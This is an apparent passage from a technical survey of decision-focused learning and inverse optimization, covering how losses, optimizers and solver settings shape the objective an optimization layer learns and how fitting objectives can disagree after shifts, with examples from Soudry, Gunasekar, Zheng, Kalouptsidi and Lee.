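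They illustrate this with a choice between two items worth 5 and 10. The self-contrastive loss is zero for predictions of 8 and 8.01, while SPO+ is zero only if the second prediction exceeds the first by at least 2.5. In the two-activity example, the self-contrastive loss is zero for weights arbitrarily close to the edge of the cone, while SPO+ is zero only for weights at least 0.22 from the edge, which is half the distance of the true weights. The theorem does not imply that every SPO+ run ends farther from the edge, because a self-contrastive run with large steps may land well inside the cone.

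The full version of the self-contrastive loss adds the regret, w·x̄ − w·x∗(ŵ), which affects the gradient only if the solver is differentiable. Mandi and colleagues argue that with a smoothed solver, the resulting gradient pushes the predictions away from the edge of the cone. In their experiments, the self-contrastive loss led to clearly higher test regret when the solver was not differentiable, while the kind of solver made little difference to SPO+.

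They also compared four losses on shortest-path, knapsack and facility placement problems, using an exact differentiable solver. The table shows regret on test problems, relative to the value of the best decision and averaged over five runs.

| Training loss | Path, 5×5 grid | Path, 10×10 grid | Knapsack, 100 items | Knapsack, 200 items | Facilities, 50 customers | Facilities, 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
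| Regret | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Squared decision error | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Self-contrastive | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| SPO+ | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The surrogate losses did better than regret itself in every column. They outperformed squared decision error less consistently. With a faster approximate solver, squared decision error reached 0.18 on the smaller knapsack, equal to the self-contrastive loss and slightly better than SPO+, which reached 0.20.

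These experiments are better evidence about how the losses fit the data than about which perfect fit they select. The predictor was linear, but the true costs were a noisy sixth-degree polynomial in the features, so the predictor probably could not reproduce every training decision. In that case, the losses differ in which errors they allow as well as in which of several perfect fits they reach.

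The same experiments include a loss, CaVE, that selects from only part of the consistent set. It measures the angle between the predicted costs and the normal cone of the constraints that bind at the true decision. When decisions must be whole numbers, this cone can exclude some costs that make the true decision optimal. Suppose a knapsack can hold only one of two items and the right choice is the first. That choice is optimal whenever the first item's value is positive and at least as high as the second's. But if the first item leaves some room in the knapsack, the capacity constraint doesn't bind, and CaVE's cone includes only values of zero or less for the second item. A negative value learned for that item would be an effect of the loss. On the knapsack problems, CaVE had a regret of 0.68 to 0.76.

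### Losses that never reach zero

The losses so far stop changing the weights once the layer fits well enough. Others, including the logistic loss, never do. Suppose training compares the target with every other corner and uses the loss

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−ŵ·(x̄ − x))),

where the sum runs over the other corners x. Each term decreases as the target's margin over that corner grows, but it never reaches zero. After the layer fits, training continues to make the weights longer and can go on changing their direction.

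Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction has a limit that does not depend on the starting point. Their main theorem covers linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with a small enough step size, on data that some linear classifier can separate. The limit is the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the solution to

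minimize ‖ŵ‖², subject to ŵ·d ≥ 1 for every data vector d.

In our example, the data vectors are the differences between the target and the other corners, (−1, 2), (2, −1) and (2, 2). The shortest weight vector that satisfies all three constraints is (1, 1), so training approaches this direction from every starting point.

Each term's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the corners with the smallest margins soon contribute most of the gradient. At the starting point ŵ = (1, 3), the closest rival is (0, 3), and its term moves the weights in the direction (2, −1), which reduces the gap between the two weights. With small steps, the weights reach about (2.45, 2.55) when their sum reaches 5. From (3, 1), they reach about (2.55, 2.45). In both cases the gap shrinks without changing sign, so the starting point still determines which activity the layer ranks higher, even though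 the direction of the weights has the same limit from both starting points.

The limit is (1, 1) whichever weights in the cone produced the data. The true weights (3, 2) and the reversed weights (2, 3) both produce the decision (2, 2), so they lead to the same training run. An analyst who found nearly equal weights might conclude that the decision-maker valued the two activities about equally, but the near-equality comes from the shape of the feasible set.

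A softmax over the corners, with probabilities proportional to exp(ŵ·x), behaves the same way in this example. Soudry and colleagues also prove a theorem for softmax classifiers, but it assumes each class has its own weight vector, whereas the corners here all share ŵ.

Convergence to the limit is usually very slow. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but for almost all data sets the distance from the limiting direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving that distance can require squaring the number of steps. (The two-activity example converges faster because its two closest rivals are mirror images.) A layer trained with such a loss may still be far from the maximum-margin direction when training stops, and the learned objective then also depends on the number of training steps.

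Soudry and colleagues show a similar pattern in an image classifier. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training error fell from 0.07% to zero and its validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The rise in validation loss would have been a poor reason to stop training, because the loss on images that remain misclassified increases as the weights grow.

The logistic loss belongs to a larger family, the Fenchel–Young losses, some of which do reach zero. A function Ω, such as a negative entropy, generates a loss of the form

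L(s; y) = Ω∗(s) + Ω(y) − s·y,

where s is the vector of scores, y is the target and Ω∗ is the convex conjugate of Ω. Shannon entropy gives the logistic loss. The Gini index gives the modified Huber loss, which is exactly zero once the margin is 1 or more. Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025), in *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, call the smallest margin with this property the separation margin. A loss has one only if the slope of its generating function stays finite at the ends of its range, and for Shannon entropy the slope is infinite there.

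The starting point again affects which weights training selects when the loss has a separation margin. The modified Huber loss, applied to the same comparisons, is zero for any weights that give the target a margin of at least 1 over each rival. Training in small steps leads from (1, 3) toward (1.8, 2.6) and from (3, 1) toward (2.6, 1.8).

These losses have the advantage of fitting quickly. Bao and colleagues study binary linear classifiers initialized at zero and prove that gradient descent with any constant step size reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps proportional to ε^(−1/2) for the modified Huber loss and ε^(−1/3) for a loss based on Rényi entropy. The classical analysis gives 1/ε. An analyst who sees the loss reach zero quickly can conclude only that the layer fits.

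### Smoothing, perturbation and scale

Smoothing shifts the set of weights that minimize the training loss. Suppose the layer subtracts (ρ/2)‖x‖² from its linear objective during training, and the loss is the squared distance between the layer's decision and the target. By the KKT conditions, the smoothed layer outputs (2, 2) exactly when ŵ − ρ(2, 2) lies in the original cone. Small steps from (1, 3) then lead toward (1.8, 2.6) if ρ = 0.5 and toward (2.2, 2.4) if ρ = 1. Raising ρ, which engineers usually choose for numerical reasons, therefore lowers ŵ₂/ŵ₁ from 1.44 to 1.09.

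If ρ is 0.1, training from the weights (1, 3) never changes them. The smoothed layer outputs exactly (0, 3) there, which is the wrong decision, and a small change in the weights does not alter that output, so the gradient is zero. The same happens for every ρ below ⅓, and training ends with weights that do not fit.

Other methods obtain a gradient by perturbing the costs and observing how the decision changes. Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, show that these methods depend on the length of the predicted cost vector, even though this length doesn't affect the decision. They use the stability radius, the largest distance within which every change in the costs leaves the decision the same. Doubling the costs doubles this radius.

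For the weights (3, 2), the stability radius is 0.45, and for (1.5, 1) it is 0.22. A perturbation of length 0.3 can therefore change the decision under (1.5, 1) but not under (3, 2). A method that relies on such perturbations leaves (3, 2) unchanged but may keep changing (1.5, 1). Long weights can still have a small radius if they lie close to the edge of the cone. For example, the radius for (1,000, 500.1) is only 0.09.

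The effect of scale differs between methods:

- In differentiable perturbed optimizers, which average the decisions over random perturbations, the gradient vanishes when the costs are much longer than the perturbations. When the costs are much shorter, the perturbed decisions depend almost entirely on the noise.
- In differentiable black-box methods, which perturb the costs in the direction of the loss gradient, very long costs also give a zero gradient. With very short costs, training on regret turns into imitation of the true decision.
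- In SPO+, very short predicted costs have no influence on the gradient. With very long ones, the gradient becomes that of an imitation loss. The margin requirement disappears in practice, as it did when (2, 3) became (6, 9).

The perturbation size is normally fixed before training, but the length of the predicted cost vector ŵ changes as the network learns, so a run can start with useful gradients and lose them later. Spitzer and Sanson propose rescaling ŵ inside the training loop, either to length 1 or by dividing it by 1 + ‖ŵ‖/κ, which keeps its length below κ. Neither rescaling changes the decision the layer makes without perturbation.

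They tested both versions with a fully connected neural network that predicted the costs, on three shortest-path and three matching data sets, with ten random starts each. Regret fell most for differentiable perturbed optimizers on one shortest-path data set, from 125.6% to 13.1% with length 1 and 15.7% with the cap. On another, regret with SPO+ fell from 21.2% to 15.4% with either version. Most other differences were small. The capped version had lower average regret than the original method in 14 of the 18 comparisons, which is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

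They also built a problem with three possible decisions, one of them extremely bad. Without rescaling, differentiable perturbed optimizers sometimes left part of the training data at the worst decision. With the cap, that share fell to zero. This supports their explanation, since they designed the experiment to make the gradients unstable. They measured regret and decisions but not the accuracy of the learned costs, so the results do not show whether rescaling improves it.

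### Optimizer and parameterization

For some problems, researchers have proved exactly which solution the optimizer reaches. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies linear models that have more parameters than data points and are trained with a loss, such as squared error, that is minimized at a finite prediction. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the solution closest to the starting point in Euclidean distance. This is because every gradient is a linear combination of the data vectors, so training never changes the parameters in any direction perpendicular to all of them. Neither the step size nor the use of random batches affects which solution it reaches.

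While its budget binds, the heating layer is a problem of this kind because its decision is a linear function of the ideals θ₁ and θ₂. As before, gradient descent keeps their sum fixed and stops when their difference is 1. Starting from (3.5, 1.5), it therefore ends at the true ideals, (3, 2).

Mirror descent gives a different answer from the same start and data. It replaces ordinary distance with another measure of distance, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, among the parameters that fit the data, it reaches those closest to the start by that measure. One version, exponentiated gradient descent, multiplies each parameter by a factor instead of adding to it. In the heating layer, the factors for the two ideals are reciprocals, so the product θ₁θ₂ stays at 5.25. Training ends at (θ₁, θ₂) = (2.85, 1.85).

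How the network stores its parameters can have a similar effect. Engineers often store the logarithm of a parameter that must be positive. If the heating layer stores log θ₁ and log θ₂ and trains them by ordinary gradient descent with small steps, the quantity that stays constant is 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂. From the same start, training ends at (2.71, 1.71). All three layers give the right decision for the two-hour budget used in training, and would for any budget up to four hours, but each has learned a different pair of ideals.

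These predictions do not always hold, even for linear models. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, does not change the result of gradient descent, but one form of it can change the result of mirror descent. Natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient according to the local geometry, can reach different solutions with different step sizes. For some norms, steepest descent does not reach the closest fit by that norm, even with infinitely small steps.

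The maximum-margin result also depends on the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same data with gradient descent and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, but Adam had not done so after two million epochs. A layer trained with Adam therefore may not have the maximum-margin objective, even if the loss is logistic.

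### Restarting the inner solver

Training an optimization layer is a form of bilevel optimization, in which an outer problem adjusts the parameters of an inner one. If the inner solver does not finish, or if the inner problem has several best solutions, the solver's starting point can affect what the layer learns. A cold start begins from the same point every time the layer runs, and a warm start begins from the solver's previous answer. Vicol and colleagues found in 2022 that the outcome of bilevel training can depend heavily on the choice between them.

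For example, suppose a layer sets the hours of heating for a room by minimizing ½(x − θ)², but its solver takes only one step, which covers half the distance from its starting point to θ. The target is two hours. With a cold start from zero, the output is θ/2, so training ends at θ = 4, which compensates for the unfinished solve. With a warm start from the previous output, the output moves closer to θ each time, so training can settle only when both equal 2. If someone later runs the solver to completion, the cold-start layer will heat the room for four hours and the warm-start layer for two.

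When two decisions tie, as (2, 2) and (3, 0) do under the weights (2, 1), the weights that training selects can also depend on where the solver starts. A solver that starts from its previous answer of (2, 2) can stay there, so the loss is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. A solver that starts at (0, 0) may instead reach (3, 0), and training then moves the weights away from the edge of the cone. If an engineer trains with warm starts and deploys with cold ones, the layer may give the wrong decision even for a problem from the training data.

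### When a network computes the weights

The margin conditions for SPO+ and the self-contrastive loss still apply when a network computes ŵ from an input, because they concern the weights the layer receives, however those weights were produced. But the network determines how a correction for one input changes the weights for others.

In the linear case, ŵ(u) = Wu, where u is a vector of features, and the training rule adds a multiple of (target − decision)uᵀ to W. If weekdays have the features (1, 0), weekends have (0, 1) and the training data contain only weekdays, training never changes the weekend weights. If those weights start at (1, 3), the layer's weekend decision remains (0, 3).

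Adding a feature that is always 1 makes weekdays (1, 1, 0) and weekends (1, 0, 1). Each correction to the weekday weights then changes the weekend weights by half as much. If both start at (1, 3) and training moves the weekday weights to (2, 2.5), the weekend weights move to (1.5, 2.75), and the layer outputs (2, 2) at weekends too. The data contain no information about weekends in either case, so the new weekend decision comes entirely from the choice of features.

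In a deep network, the features change during training, and the theorems above mostly do not cover this. Gunasekar and colleagues' results on the closest fit concern linear models, and Bao and colleagues' results concern binary linear classifiers. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to a deep network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but only when a single layer is trained, the loss converges to zero and the units eventually stop switching on and off. Even then, the maximum margin is a property of that layer's parameters in a network that outputs a single score, not of the weights of an optimization problem.

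The experiments leave a similar gap, because Mandi and colleagues used linear predictors, while Spitzer and Sanson used a neural network but did not examine which costs it had learned. For a deep network that feeds an optimization layer, these results give some information about where training can stop, but they do not predict which of the possible objectives it will reach.

### Does training select the simplest objective?

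If training always selected the simplest objective that fits, an analyst could look for that objective without knowing how the engineers had trained the layer. The theorems give this idea some support if a shorter parameter vector counts as simpler. Gradient descent on squared error, started at zero, finds the shortest parameter vector that fits. The maximum-margin solution is the shortest vector that gives every comparison a margin of at least 1.

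However, this sense of "simple" is narrow and depends on the optimizer. Gunasekar and colleagues use an example with a single data point, which has features 1 and 2 and label 1. The parameters fit if v₁ + 2v₂ = 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4). Mirror descent with an entropy measure, started where that measure is smallest, ends at (0.5, 0.25). Each result is the simplest fit by its own optimizer's measure, but the two differ in which feature has the larger weight.

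A person would probably choose the parameters (1, 0) or (0, 0.5) instead, which also fit, because each uses only one feature and so gives a rule that is easier to state. Gradient descent spreads the weight over both features because that makes the parameter vector shorter.

Even this limited preference for short vectors disappears with other starting points. From (1, 1), gradient descent on the same data point ends at (0.6, 0.2), which is the fitting vector closest to the start rather than the shortest one. Training with a separation-margin loss can stop at many different objectives. In the two-activity example, the self-contrastive loss doesn't change any starting weights inside the cone, even if they need a complicated description.

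The simplest objective need not be the true one. In the two-activity example, the logistic loss leads toward equal weights, arguably the simplest answer, but the true weights are (3, 2). Anyone arguing that a layer learned an objective because it is simple therefore has to specify the measure of simplicity and explain why this training procedure would minimize it. They also need separate evidence that the process behind the data was simple in the same sense.

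## Testing whether the fitting objectives disagree after a shift

A wrong objective does no harm in deployment if every objective in the consistent set leads to the same decision there. An analyst can check this using only the consistent set and a description of the new conditions, without knowing which objective training selected.

The worst-case disagreement of a shift is the largest regret, judged by one member of the consistent set, of a decision chosen by another. For a layer that maximizes a linear objective over a new feasible set F′,

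D = max over w and ŵ in C of [ max over x in F′ of w·x − w·x∗(ŵ) ].

C is the consistent set, ŵ is the objective that the layer learned, and w is the true one. Either could be any member of C, so the maximum runs over both. Regret grows with the length of w, so the weights need a common scale. In the two-activity example, we make them sum to 5, as the true weights (3, 2) do. The set also has to exclude the edges of the cone, where decisions tie, so D may be a limit that no pair of objectives reaches.

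### Two shifts of the two-activity example

Suppose first that both machines' limits fall from 6 hours to 4.5. Both machines are then full at (1.5, 1.5), as they were at (2, 2), so the normal cone is the same. Every fitting objective has its optimum at (1.5, 1.5), so D is zero. A layer with weights (2, 3) gives the right decision even though it ranks the activities in the wrong order.

No change in the machine hours can make these objectives disagree. For example, if machine A gets 13 hours and machine B still has 6, the best decision is (0, 6) whenever w₂/w₁ is above ½, which is true throughout the consistent set.

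By contrast, if the hours stay at 6 and the two activities are limited to three units in total, (3, 0) is optimal for half of the consistent set and (0, 3) for the other half. The wrong choice still earns 6 instead of 9 under the true weights, but an analyst who does not know those weights has to allow for a larger loss. As w approaches (3.33, 1.67), at the edge of the cone, the value of (3, 0) approaches 10 and the value of (0, 3) approaches 5. D is therefore 5, half the value of the best decision.

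The fitting objectives can also disagree when the choice matters little. If the limit on the total is 3.9 units instead of 3, they still disagree, but only between (2.1, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.1). The wrong choice is worse by 0.3 under the true weights and by at most 0.5 under any fitting objective.

In general, the fitting objectives agree after a shift exactly when some decision in the new feasible set is optimal under all of them, which means that the normal cone at that decision contains the whole consistent set. If there is no such decision, then whatever the layer outputs, another feasible decision is better under at least one fitting objective.

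With two activities, an analyst can use the constraints to check whether the fitting objectives will disagree. A new constraint makes them disagree only if its coefficient vector lies strictly inside the cone between (2, 1) and (1, 2), as (1, 1) does. The constraint 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7 also rules out the old decision, but (3, 1) lies outside the cone, so every fitting objective gives the same new decision, (1.6, 2.2).

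For larger linear problems, the analyst can list the corners of F′ that are best under at least one fitting objective. For each such corner z and each rival corner x, a linear program finds the w in C that maximizes w·(x − z), and D is the largest of these maximum values. If the layer is already trained, z is its decision, so there are far fewer programs to solve. However, the analyst can't tell from this result whether the layer is right. A layer that happened to learn (3, 2) outputs (3, 0) under the three-unit limit, and its worst-case regret is 5, the same as for a layer that learned (2, 3).

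The definition also applies to control and planning layers, with new states, dynamics or horizons in place of F′. For the unconstrained linear-quadratic controllers described earlier, the fitting objectives all give the same first action at any state in the affine hull of the observed states. For planners with unbounded rewards, the transfer lemma implies that D has no upper limit when the dynamics change.

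### Auditing a decision that stays fixed

*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) studies organizations that choose a plan once and keep it for years. The plan z₀ had the lowest expected cost under the old conditions, given preferences θ that the organization never wrote down. An auditor who knows the form of the objective but not θ wants to know whether the plan is still good enough.

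The optimality gap is the plan's expected cost under the new conditions minus the lowest expected cost available. Each θ in the consistent set gives its own gap, and Zheng and colleagues call the interval from the smallest gap to the largest the identified range. If the whole range is at or below the organization's tolerance τ, the plan is adequate. If the whole range is above τ, the organization should choose a new plan. If τ falls inside the range, the verdict is indeterminate.

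More data from the new conditions cannot shrink the range. They give a more precise estimate of those conditions, but the preferences affect only the old plan, and every θ in the set explains that plan equally well. When the range straddles τ, a preference that makes the plan adequate and one that makes it harmful produce the same data. Any test therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so a test that rarely raises false alarms also rarely detects the harm.

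But the auditor may not need to know θ. Suppose a factory keeps making the decision (2, 2) after both machines' limits rise to 7.5 hours. Under every fitting objective, the best decision is now (2.5, 2.5) and the old one loses a fifth of the best value, so the factory should change its plan. When the weights are scaled to sum to 5, the loss is 2.5 under each of these objectives, so the width is zero.

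The width can also be nonzero. Zheng and colleagues computed the range for a linear program with six possible decisions and three preference weights. The consistent set covered 40.6% of the possible weights, and the tolerance was 0.005, or 2% of the current decision's cost.

| Change in conditions | Identified range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Costs vary differently around the same averages | 0 to 0 | Adequate |
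| Current decision costs 25% more | 0 to 0.088 | Indeterminate |
| Current decision costs 95% more | 0.084 to 0.335 | Choose again |
| A rival costs 29% less | 0 to 0.099 | Indeterminate |
| A rival costs 76% less | 0.127 to 0.267 | Choose again |

The range is almost three times as wide after a 95% increase as after a 25% increase, yet only the larger increase gives a clear result. The first row holds only if the organization cares just about average cost. If it cared about its worst outcomes, a change in how much costs vary could matter.

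To find the upper end of the range of gaps, they solved one linear program for each alternative, which finds the fitting preference that makes that alternative's advantage largest. A single linear program gives the lower end. When exact computation is too hard, they suggest collecting many preferences that nearly explain the plan, for example by changing the starting point or the regularization of the fit, and reporting the range of gaps across them.

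Their statistical test, RADAR, estimates the gap from samples. It fits one θ to the old plan, uses half of the new data to find a rival plan, and compares the two plans on the other half. It raises an alarm if the rival's advantage exceeds τ by more than chance would explain. With enough data, the estimate differs from the true gap by at most the width of the range. An auditor who has an upper bound on the width can add that bound to τ, which keeps false alarms rare but makes the test less sensitive.

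Zheng and colleagues tested RADAR on a stock-planning task made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Each picture represented one unit of demand. A shop divided its capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories, which made up 60%, 25% and 15% of demand. The shop's unknown preferences determined how much a shortage in each group counted.

A harmless shift replaced T-shirts with shirts and sandals with ankle boots but kept the three shares the same. One harmful shift moved the shares toward a third each. A second harmful shift changed the best allocation but barely affected the cost of the current allocation. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 repetitions, with a 5% limit on false alarms and a tolerance of 10% of the lowest cost. A shift of size 1 goes all the way to the new conditions.

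| Shift | Size | RADAR | Change in average context | Change in context distribution | Change in plan's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.3 | 4% | 44% | 90% | 4% |
| Harmless | 1.0 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Toward equal shares | 0.3 | 50% | 30% | 100% | 94% |
| Toward equal shares | 1.0 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Cost barely changes | 0.3 | 14% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Cost barely changes | 1.0 | 74% | 18% | 80% | 6% |

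RADAR was the only test that usually detected both harmful shifts at full size and did not flag the harmless one, though it was not always the most sensitive. Tests for a change in the pictures flagged the shirts and boots, and the test for a change in cost missed the last shift.

However, this experiment is a weak test of ambiguity. If the shop gives some capacity to every group, the KKT conditions and the requirement that the preference weights sum to 1 determine those weights uniquely. The linear program above is a better test of what happens when the weights are not uniquely determined.

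The third study applied RADAR to a real plan, which grouped Atlanta's 78 police beats into six zones from December 2011 to March 2019. Zheng and colleagues assumed that planners wanted to balance an unknown mix of response time and workload across the zones, and estimated the mix from the plan. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a 1% limit on false alarms, RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016 and continued to do so afterwards. A standard test for changes in the data raised an alarm at every check.

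Later events fit this timing. An earlier analysis found that workload variance across zones rose by 18% in 2017, and the department reported that the 2019 plan reduced workload imbalance by 43% and response times to urgent calls by 5.8%. But this is one plan in one city, and nobody knows when the old plan became inadequate. The alarm date also depends on the assumed objective. Zheng and colleagues call the alarm a model-based early warning and caution that the estimated gap may not match real losses if the objective has the wrong form.

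Their audit concerns a fixed plan, whereas an optimization layer solves its problem again in every new context. Solving again usually helps, but with a wrong objective it can make things worse. Suppose the decision is (1.5, 1.5) when the two machines' limits return to 6 hours and the three-unit limit takes effect. Under the true weights, this decision is worth 7.5 and the best one is worth 9. A layer with the weights (2, 3) switches to (0, 3), which is worth only 6. Across the consistent set, the old decision falls short of the best one by at most 2.5, half the worst-case disagreement of 5. An audit of the old decision can therefore understate the risk of letting the layer choose a new one.

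### Counterfactuals in economics

Economists use past choices to infer what people or firms want, then predict what they would choose if they solved their decision problem again under a new policy. This prediction, called a counterfactual, is identified if every payoff function that fits the past choices leads to the same prediction.

In a dynamic discrete choice model, a firm repeatedly chooses among a few actions that affect its future state, and random shocks to its payoffs make its choices vary. Under the most common assumption about the shocks, the firm is a maximum-entropy softmax planner like the one described earlier, so its choices again determine its payoffs only up to potential shaping.

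A firm that can enter or leave a market shows what this does to predictions. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and compare two sets of payoffs:

| | Profit per year | Cost of entering | Scrap value on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.7 | 10 | 6 |
| Second set | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |

The two sets differ by shaping, with a potential of 6 for being in the market. Staying in the market forever is worth 7 under the first set and 1 under the second. Under both, a firm outside would lose 3 by entering, and a firm inside gains 1 by staying instead of collecting the scrap value. No observer could therefore tell the sets apart from a firm's choices under the current rules.

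If the government pays each entrant a flat 4, both sets predict that outside firms will enter and gain 1. But if it pays 40% of the cost of entering, the predictions differ. Under the first set, the cost falls to 6 and firms enter. Under the second, it falls to 2.4, which is still more than the market is worth, so they stay out.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which changes have this problem when the form of the payoffs is unrestricted:

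| Change | Do all fitting payoffs predict the same behavior? |
|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to payoffs | Yes |
| Removing an action | Yes, with an extra condition if some states disappear too |
| Changing payoffs by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions that the data must satisfy |
| Giving one group the payoffs of another | No, except in special cases |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Generally no |

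The pattern arises because two fitting payoff functions differ by shaping terms, which cancel over time. Adding the same amount to both functions leaves these terms unchanged, and removing an action leaves them unchanged for the remaining actions, so they still cancel. A percentage subsidy rescales the term for entering but not those for staying or leaving, so the terms no longer cancel.

Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can identify more counterfactuals if they are correct. For example, most published predictions about more volatile markets are identified under the researchers' parametric models. But a prediction about welfare can remain ambiguous even when the prediction about behavior is not.

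Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show the difference in a model of American farmland. An earlier study by Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, because the choices alone could not determine them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land resale prices as extra evidence and rejected this restriction. The old and new models still predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax would cause, and in some cases the predicted responses went in opposite directions.

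When a counterfactual is not identified, economists can still compute the smallest and largest answers that fit the data, much as Zheng and colleagues do for the optimality gap. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* under mild restrictions, such as requiring entry costs to be positive. They reexamined a 2007 comparison of three kinds of export subsidy, which had found the highest net returns for subsidies to export revenue and the lowest for subsidies to the cost of entering export markets. The ranking held under weaker assumptions than the original study's, but only if scrap values did not vary between states. Without that condition, subsidies to entry costs could have the highest net returns.

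### Trained predictors under new constraints

Lee and colleagues ran a direct test for decision-focused learning by training predictors under one set of constraints and testing them under others, without changing how the true costs were generated. Their own method, PEAR, uses the regret gradient formula described at the start. In linear problems, it also adds back a little of the prediction error that the formula removes.

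One task was to find the lowest-cost route across a 5×5 grid. In training, routes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right. In the test, they ran from the bottom left to the top right, so the vertical edges pointed the other way. A linear model predicted the 40 edge costs from five features, with 1,000 training examples. The table gives the results for the simplest version of the task, in which the true costs were a quadratic function of the features. Regret is a percentage of the best route's cost, averaged over five runs.

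| Training method | Squared error of predicted costs | Regret, training direction | Regret, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit to the costs | 0.00 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| PEAR | 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.32% |
| Differentiable black-box | 0.10 | 0.51% | 3.59% |
| SPO+ | 0.31 | 0.12% | 9.38% |
| LAVA (compares neighboring corners) | 1.16 | 0.10% | 16.84% |
| Perturbed Fenchel–Young loss | 1.78 | 0.18% | 9.38% |

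All six methods chose nearly optimal routes in the training direction. In the new direction, their regret ranged from 0.14% to almost 17%. Regret there mostly increased with the error in the predicted costs, which the training decisions had concealed. (Some of that error may be harmless scale, especially for the last method.)

Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused methods memorized the best paths. Shaping is a more specific possible explanation. Adding 10 to the cost of every edge into a crossing and subtracting 10 from every edge out of it does not change how routes in the training direction compare. This is true in every training example, so more examples would not correct such an error.

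If the vertical edges are reversed and each predicted cost stays with the same stretch of the grid, the predicted costs of some routes will be wrong. A route that comes up from below and turns right at the crossing uses two edges that used to lead out of it, so its predicted cost is 20 too low. The predicted cost of a route that arrives from the left and turns up is 20 too high. Fitting the costs directly prevents this error, and the component that PEAR adds back may help limit it.

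In the hardest version of the task, where the costs followed an eighth-degree polynomial, the best method depended on the direction. PEAR's regret was 4.2% in the training direction and 21.4% in the new one, while the direct fit's was 15.4% and 14.0%. Anyone who chose between the two by their results under the training constraints would have picked the one that did worse after the shift.

Decision-focused learning transferred much better in a knapsack task with 100 items. Lee and colleagues trained the predictors with a knapsack that could hold half the items' total weight, then tested them with capacities of 30%, 70% and 90%. In the hardest version, PEAR's regret was 0.44% at the training capacity, 1.63% at 30%, 0.55% at 70% and 1.23% at 90%. The direct fit's regret was 2.29% at the training capacity and between 2.0% and 4.3% at the others. Across all versions and new capacities, PEAR had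 the lowest regret in 10 of 12 cases, and SPO+ was slightly better in the other two.

The constraints probably explain much of this difference. A single knapsack decision shows which items are worth taking but not how they rank, so objectives that fit it could disagree at a smaller capacity. But the cutoff falls between different items in different examples, and a shared linear predictor has to fit them all. The predictor can still fit every example if it subtracts an amount proportional to each item's weight from that item's value. As long as the knapsack is full, this error subtracts the same total from every selection, so it remains harmless when the capacity changes.

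Predicting negative values for items whose true values are positive does harm only when the capacity is so large that the knapsack should include those items, because the layer leaves them out. This would explain why, in the version with quadratic values, the regret of the perturbed Fenchel–Young loss rose from 0.5% at the training capacity to 0.9% at 70% and 5.1% at 90%.

The third task was to choose a portfolio of large American stocks. The test allowed short selling, a bet that a stock will fall, but training did not. Two of the methods trained through differentiable layers, one using OptNet's solver and the other CVXPYLayers. Regret was high throughout, so none of the methods predicted returns well.

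| Training method | No short selling | Short positions up to 10% per stock | Up to 100% per stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit to returns | 90.8% | 119.9% | 138.3% |
| PEAR | 85.4% | 124.1% | 153.4% |
| OptNet's solver | 87.9% | 129.3% | 162.4% |
| CVXPYLayers | 87.4% | 129.8% | 167.6% |

The direct fit was worst under the training constraints and best under all the new ones. Without short selling, a stock that the layer already leaves out stays out even if its predicted return falls further. When short selling is allowed, the size of that prediction affects the portfolio.

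These experiments used the true costs to measure regret after the shift. An engineer without them can still train several layers that fit equally well, run them all under the new constraints and compare their decisions. If the decisions differ, each layer's objective can be used to calculate the regret of the other layers' decisions, and the largest of these regrets is a lower bound on the worst-case disagreement. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the training runs may all have converged to similar objectives. In the two-activity example, ten layers trained from (3, 1) with a step size of 0.5 would all output (3, 0) under the three-unit limit, although (0, 3) is better under half of the consistent set.

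## Narrowing the set and choosing within it

If the objectives that fit the data give different results under conditions that matter, a designer can collect evidence to rule some of them out or choose carefully among them. Collecting evidence is the stronger remedy, but it requires someone to make new decisions or measure true costs.

### Adding informative problems

In the two-activity example, one day with the three-unit limit halved the cone of fitting weights from 36.9 to 18.4 degrees. Repeating the old problem could not have done this, however many times it was repeated. A new problem narrows the set exactly when the fitting objectives lead to different decisions on it, so the test for disagreement after a shift can also be used to find useful experiments. The limit 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7, for example, would not narrow the set, because every fitting objective leads to the same decision under it.

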